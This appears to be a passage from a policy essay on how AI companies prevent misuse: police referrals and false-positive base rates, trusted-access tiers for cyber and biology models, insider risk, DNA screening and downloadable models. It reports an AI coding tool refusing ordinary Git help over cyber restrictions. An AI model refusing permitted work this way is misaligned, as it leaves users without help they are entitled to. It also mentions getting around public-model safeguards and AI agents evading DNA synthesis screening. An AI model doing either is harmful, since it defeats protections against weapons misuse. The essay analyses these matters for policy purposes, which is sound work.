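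In the billion-user example, the company could miss fewer real cases by accepting more false positives. It could tell its reviewers to be more cautious, so that they keep 95 per cent of real cases flagged but clear only 95 per cent of harmless users. It could also make the software more sensitive, so that it catches 95 per cent of real cases but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless users.

| Policy | Real cases reported | Other people reported |
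|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 81 | 1,000 |
| More cautious reviewers | 86 | 5,000 |
| More sensitive software | 86 | 10,000 |
| Both | 90 | 50,000 |

With both changes, the company finds nine more would-be attackers and reports 49,000 more harmless people, or more than 5,000 for each extra attacker. This might still be worth doing if every report led to a polite visit and each attacker would otherwise kill many people. It would not be worth it if the police had too many reports to follow up properly, as the FBI did with the NSA's tips, or if armed officers broke down the door each time. The reviewers would also have to read about a million flagged accounts instead of 100,000, so their accuracy would probably fall.

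OpenAI has also introduced responses that do not involve the police. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations with people who seem fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might pause their accounts if this kept happening. These measures give the company some options between a ban and a police report. In June 2025 the staff debate seems to have been mainly about whether to call the police as well as ban the user.

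Other changes apply to everyone. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, regardless of a user's age or reason for asking. Like the two-person rule, such a limit can be applied without accusing anyone. It makes ChatGPT less useful to people such as historians and journalists, although much of the information is available elsewhere.

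### Referrals and arrests

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, which it says are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The company also did not say how many users it had flagged or how many referrals turned out to be mistakes. Without these numbers, nobody outside the company can work out how often a referral is right.

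At this rate OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, close to the total of 1,081 in the billion-user example. The similarity does not support the example's assumptions, because the real referrals include threats against single victims, which are much more common than plans for mass murder.

OpenAI supported its claim about disrupting plots with links to two news reports. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He seems to have been detained around 20 June, which would mean that OpenAI reported him before the period covered by its figure of 200.

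His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter because a sentence that looks like a plan may be an answer to the chatbot's question, or part of a story the user was writing with it.

The other link was to a report about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Neither case involved a plan to kill large numbers of people, so they are not evidence that OpenAI can find someone with catastrophic intent, though it may have had good reasons to report both men or prevented a murder.

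Anthropic has also reported a user to the police. A woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company decided the threat was credible. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a serious felony in Florida. The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a "diary".

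An arrest like this does little to confirm that the flag was right, because the alleged crime is writing the threat and the main evidence for it is the same conversation that was flagged. It remains unclear whether she would have attacked anyone, and debatable whether someone writing in what she thinks is a private diary has threatened anybody.

### What the companies could publish

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and a new one every six months after that. It has not committed to including particular statistics. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026. These requests came from governments, so they don't count how often OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative.

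Anthropic publishes more about bans. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Almost 11 per cent of appeals succeeded, compared with about 3 per cent in each half of 2025, according to its earlier reports. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or banned more people for reasons that were easy to disprove. Only 0.4 per cent of bans were reversed, but few banned users appealed, so the true error rate could be much higher.

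These totals cover every kind of violation, including using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. The company gives no separate figures for violence or for referrals to the police. In September it announced that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, as WDBO reported. It described these cases as its most notable ones rather than typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how often its staff investigate a harmless biologist.

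A useful report would give the number of accounts at each stage, from the first flag to the police referral, with threats of mass violence counted separately from threats against one person. It would also include what the police found. Officers will not always tell the company, but even the number of referrals with no known outcome would help.

Estimating how many attackers a company misses is harder. A random sample of accounts would be almost useless, because in the billion-user example a sample of 100,000 would probably contain none of the 100 people with the intent. But OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account by searching for her after her name became public. If it did the same for everyone charged with a planned mass attack, it could count how many had used ChatGPT and how many its software had flagged beforehand, and check what its reviewers had decided.

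## Deciding how far an AI misuse strategy can depend on knowing the user

A company that relies on monitoring looks for dangerous people among users who already have access. Under trusted access, it first blocks a dangerous capability for everyone, then opens it to users whose identity, employer and purpose it has checked. It has to consider the user as well as the request because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. For example, a bank's security tester and a thief may both want a program that breaks into the bank's network, but only the tester has permission.

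Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's approach in April as a shift from restricting what its models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company doesn't want to decide arbitrarily who may defend themselves. It hopes to rely on objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time.

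### The cyber and biology schemes

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and testing repairs, and adults can apply for it as individuals. Daybreak Red covers attacking systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and only organisations can apply for it. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest specialist model, requires further approval. OpenAI is offering it to a small number of customers first because it could make cyberattacks much worse in the wrong hands, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*.

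OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures what each tier unlocks. The company tested its models with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws together. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of these requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent for Blue users. The specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue approval therefore unlocks almost none of the most dangerous help. It mainly benefits people doing ordinary defensive work, which the public model's filters sometimes block.

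Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers.

| Tier | What it unlocks | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, and building tools for them | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

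An individual applicant needs a passport or other official photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must confirm that it carries out background checks and uses secure devices, and must supply evidence of its work, such as professional certificates or a redacted report from a past test. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every Specialized Access application.

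In biology, OpenAI deals with organisations. The application form for its general models, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires applicants to prove who they are, where they work and that they have authority to apply. The research must also fit the institution's mission. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two further tiers for the company's specialist biology models. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier biology, and only a limited set of approved organisations can use its newest model. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists who want its more advanced capabilities.

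Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, while only vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says they are the same underlying model. Safeguards block or limit Fable in risky areas. The public product therefore has the dangerous capability too, and someone who gets around the safeguards can use it without Anthropic's approval. This means that vetting Mythos users can be no more effective at preventing misuse than the safeguards on Fable.

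The companies have published only scattered figures on how many users they admit. In April OpenAI planned to expand its cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Far fewer get the strongest models. CyberMaterial reported in June that about 30 partners had an updated version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that in June the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions. Anthropic has separately extended Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos to secure critical software, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. None of these figures includes rejected applicants.

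### A different kind of mistake

Under trusted access, a reviewer checks whether each applicant has a legitimate need and withholds the capability if that is unclear. This changes the base-rate problem because nobody has to identify the malicious users. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 10 of them want to do harm, and the checks stop 9 of those 10 and 10 per cent of everyone else. The company refuses about 10,000 people, and only about 1 in 1,100 of them wants to do harm.

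A refusal is therefore almost worthless as evidence against someone, and a company should not treat it as grounds for calling the police. But a harmless person who is refused loses access to a tool, not their liberty, so weighing the harm of each kind of mistake can justify far more refusals than arrests. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the hostile applicants would have used the tool to kill 1,000 people. Refusing nine hostile applicants would then save 90 lives on average, or one life for about every 110 harmless people refused. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the harmless people would have done with the tool. Some might have used it to develop a vaccine.

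Because the base rate is low, a company's approvals will also look good even if its checks are weak. In this example, 1 in 90,000 approved users is hostile, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the company had approved everyone. With a few thousand approved users, the company would probably see no attack in either case, so a clean record is weak evidence that its checks work, as it is for the nuclear programmes.

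### Who loses access

The checks favour people with employers and certificates. People who apply to Anthropic as individuals can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm with neither industry accreditation nor a recent credit for finding a flaw must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is open only to laboratories at American universities. A laboratory in Kenya or Bangladesh would need to belong to an institution with a business or enterprise agreement, which a poorer university is less likely to be able to afford.

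These rules rely on credentials because a reviewer can look up a certificate or a company registration in a few minutes, but has no quick way to tell whether an unknown hobbyist means well. As a result, a talented student may fail the check because nobody has yet vouched for them, while an attacker with a respectable job passes.

Legitimate users can also be blocked by mistake. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding tool for help with new settings in Git, a common program for tracking changes to code. The tool refused, citing restrictions on cyber content, and pointed to the verification form. Passing verification doesn't always solve the problem. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user reports losing Daybreak access the day after receiving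 it and being shown as ineligible after trying to verify again. We can't tell from these complaints how often such mistakes happen. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, but that helps most if they know what was missing the first time.

Trusted access also gives AI companies power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that these companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, so a security firm without approval may lose customers to an approved rival. Governments can restrict access further. When Mythos 5 returned in June, it went only to organisations in the United States, and it was unclear which ones. A hospital in another country could face the same attackers without being able to use the model for defence.

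### Why a hostile insider passes

Identity and employment checks can establish who someone is and what they do, but not what they want. Bruce Ivins, for example, had a real post and a genuine reason to work with anthrax. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) treats insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, which makes a model's own safeguards less effective.

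Banks have known about this weakness for decades. In most countries they must check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 opened American bank accounts in their own names, and staff of the 9/11 Commission found that no bank had reported any of their transactions as suspicious before the attacks. A stricter identity check would not have helped, because the names were real and the transactions looked ordinary. After the attacks, the real names helped investigators trace the money.

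Like AI companies, banks have more to fear from missing a criminal than from reporting an innocent customer. Many therefore file reports to protect themselves, and investigators have long complained about the quality of those reports. Some banks have closed the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer firms and charities working in war zones, because checking them properly cost more than their business was worth. An AI company under similar pressure could stop accepting applicants from countries where documents are hard to verify.

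OpenAI relies partly on employers to deal with insiders. Its biology form asks customers to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls on insider risk and a named person responsible for insider threats. Customers must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. This is sensible because a supervisor sees far more of a scientist than OpenAI does. But customers confirm these controls only by ticking a box, and employers often overlook warning signs in their own staff.

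Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users also reduce the insider risk, because fewer people with access means fewer who could turn hostile. At Sageman's rate, 10,000 people chosen at random would include a new terrorist about once every 3,300 years. But approved users are not a random sample, and someone planning an attack that needs a restricted model has a strong reason to apply for it, seek a job at an organisation that has it, or steal an approved user's account. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, which make accounts harder to steal.

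### What gets through when several attackers try

Checks that would usually stop one attacker can easily let through at least one of ten. By the same reasoning as for Bostrom's surveillance system, if each of *N* attackers independently has a probability *d* of being stopped, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − *dᴺ*.

| Chance of stopping each attacker | One attacker | Ten attackers | One hundred attackers |
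|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the chance of a failure below 5 per cent with ten attackers, the checks would have to stop each one about 99.5 per cent of the time.

One attacker who keeps reapplying can have the same effect as many attackers. An applicant to Anthropic's programme who reapplied every seven days could make 52 applications in a year. If reviewers judged each application independently and had a 90 per cent chance of refusing it, the applicant would almost certainly get in. A company can prevent this by linking applications from the same person, which may achieve more than making the form stricter.

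Real attackers are not independent either. If a forged company registration fools the reviewers once, it will probably fool them again, and other attackers may hear about it. A shared weakness like this doesn't change the average number of attackers who get through, but their successes come in clusters, so the AI company might go years without a failure and then have several at once.

Someone who gets access to a model has not yet carried out an attack, and may still need materials, skill and time. Suppose the AI company's screening stops 90 per cent of attackers, and a second barrier, such as a check by a DNA supplier, independently stops 90 per cent of the rest. Then 1 attacker in 100 would pass both, and the chance that at least one of ten gets through would fall from 65 per cent to about 10 per cent. To get the same result alone, the company's screening would have to stop 99 per cent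 of attackers.

### Strategies that identify fewer people, or none

Most other ways of preventing misuse depend less on knowing who the attackers are. They differ in who bears the burden and in whether they still work when someone can download a capable model and run it privately.

| Strategy | Whom it must identify | Main cost | If attackers can download a capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | Everyone who uses the capability | Legitimate users refused | They avoid the check |
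| Refusing dangerous requests from everyone | Nobody | Experts lose the help too | They avoid the refusal |
| Removing hazardous knowledge | Nobody | Weaker models for some research | They may be able to put it back |
| Controlling materials | Buyers of dangerous items | Delays for laboratories | It still works, but AI may help them evade it |
| Detecting outbreaks | Nobody | Constant public spending | It still works |
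| Hardening defences | Nobody | Spending before any attack | It still works |

#### Refusing everyone

Refusing a dangerous request no matter who makes it avoids accusing anyone of malicious intent, and most scientists seem to lose little by it. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent with its safeguards, compared with 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2. The loss is greatest for people whose legitimate work is closest to the danger, such as security researchers, who would get little use from a model that completes 1.5 per cent of requests for advanced techniques.

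#### Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers can also keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, and the model performed poorly on tasks involving those viruses. But anyone can download Evo 2, and researchers later trained it further on data from 110 of the missing viruses. According to Chan and colleagues, it then showed a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade the immune system. Leaving out the data also makes a model less useful to people developing vaccines.

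*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes controlling the data that makes such retraining possible. It sorts biological data into five levels and would leave the lowest, which contains the vast majority of the data, unrestricted. For especially sensitive data, approved scientists would send their programs to a secure computing facility and take away only results that someone had checked. The facility would still have to vet its users, so the plan depends partly on identification, but a vetted insider could not simply copy the data. The plan covers newly created data and can't restrict what is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that it would need revision if models could learn dangerous skills from genetic sequences alone, without experimental results.

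#### Controlling materials

Someone who designs a virus on a computer still needs physical DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. If an order matches, they can ask who the customer is, where they work and what the DNA is for. These companies are better placed to check identity than chatbot providers, because few customers order anything dangerous and staff have time to contact an employer. As with other identity checks, though, an insider at a respected institute can give convincing answers.

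The legal duty to screen has been patchy. A 2024 American framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders, but it did not bind suppliers whose customers had no federal money. In May 2025 an executive order directed officials to revise or replace it. Britain's 2024 guidance was voluntary. A supplier that screens when its competitors don't bears the cost and may lose customers, which is a good reason to make screening compulsory for all suppliers.

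Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point but describe two growing problems. Laboratories can now buy benchtop machines that make DNA, so they don't have to order each sequence. Screening software has also relied largely on similarity to known threats, while AI can design sequences that have the same function but look different. In one set of tests, every AI agent outperformed the median human expert at evading synthesis screening. Suppliers will therefore need software that checks a sequence's function as well as its similarity to known threats.

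#### Detecting outbreaks and hardening defences

Health authorities can look for an unusual disease in hospitals or sewage without knowing whether anyone released it. The same system detects natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so it is useful even if no attacker appears. It can raise false alarms, but these usually lead to another laboratory test rather than a police visit. Its main limitation is that it works only after people have been infected. Some AI companies support this work. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers sponsored access to developers of early-detection and other preparedness tools.

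Hardening means making an attack less harmful, for example by repairing software, stockpiling protective equipment or preparing vaccines. It protects people against attackers nobody has identified, but somebody has to pay for it in advance. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people defending essential services. Once a software flaw is found, someone still has to write a repair, and thousands of organisations may have to install it.

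### How downloadable models limit a provider's control

Trusted access and refusals work only while users reach the model through a company. Someone running a downloaded model can skip the identity check, and no reviewer will see the conversation. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of AI tools for biology that examined 57 leading ones in detail. Of the tools the survey considered potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source. It also found that tools with more potential for misuse were no harder to get than the others.

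OpenAI says in its action plan that the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities are unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long. If so, trusted access gives defenders a head start, and its value depends on what they can do in that time. A few months may be enough to fix a serious flaw in a web browser, but developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population usually takes much longer. A delay is therefore more useful in cybersecurity than in biology, unless governments use it to prepare for outbreaks.

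Trusted-access checks are worth keeping because a downloaded model may be less capable than the best restricted one, running it well takes skill, and many attackers will use whatever is easiest. But these reasons don't justify relying on the checks, since the most capable and determined attackers are the most likely to find another model.

### The case for identification as one layer

Experts who have considered several safeguards together tend to favour combining them. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and accomplished forecasters about the yearly risk of a deadly epidemic caused by people. The experts expected the risk to rise considerably if AI models could match leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. They thought most of the increase would disappear if governments made DNA screening compulsory and the most capable models stayed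 proprietary, with strong safeguards. They were not relying on anyone to identify the attackers in advance. These are judgments about events that have hardly ever happened, so they deserve less weight than measurements.

Identification adds most to such a combination if Amodei is right that people who want to commit mass killings rarely have the ability to. Requiring users to have a job, a certificate or a laboratory restores some of the obstacle that AI threatens to remove. The check can work without detecting intent, as long as credentials are rarer among would-be attackers than among legitimate users.

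It also makes strict refusals easier to accept, because defenders can still get the help they need. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, each of which could give an attacker more control of a machine. If the company had refused such work to everyone, criminals with other tools might have found some of those flaws first. Fixing a flaw protects everyone who uses the system, including people no AI company would have approved.

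Finally, identifying users makes monitoring easier. The software in the billion-user example raised about 100,000 false alarms. With 10,000 approved users, the same error rate would produce about one. The real rate would be much higher, since a professional tester's work closely resembles an attack, but even at 5 per cent the software would wrongly flag only 500 people. Reviewers would know where each of them worked and could ask what they were doing.

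These advantages are greatest for capabilities that few people need and that could do serious harm. For help that millions of students and programmers use, the same checks would exclude far more people, and reviewers would have less time for each application. Approved users also need limits, since one of them may be hostile or may have lost control of their account. In every tier, Anthropic bans activities such as extortion and mass data destruction, and OpenAI keeps some safeguards even for Daybreak Red.
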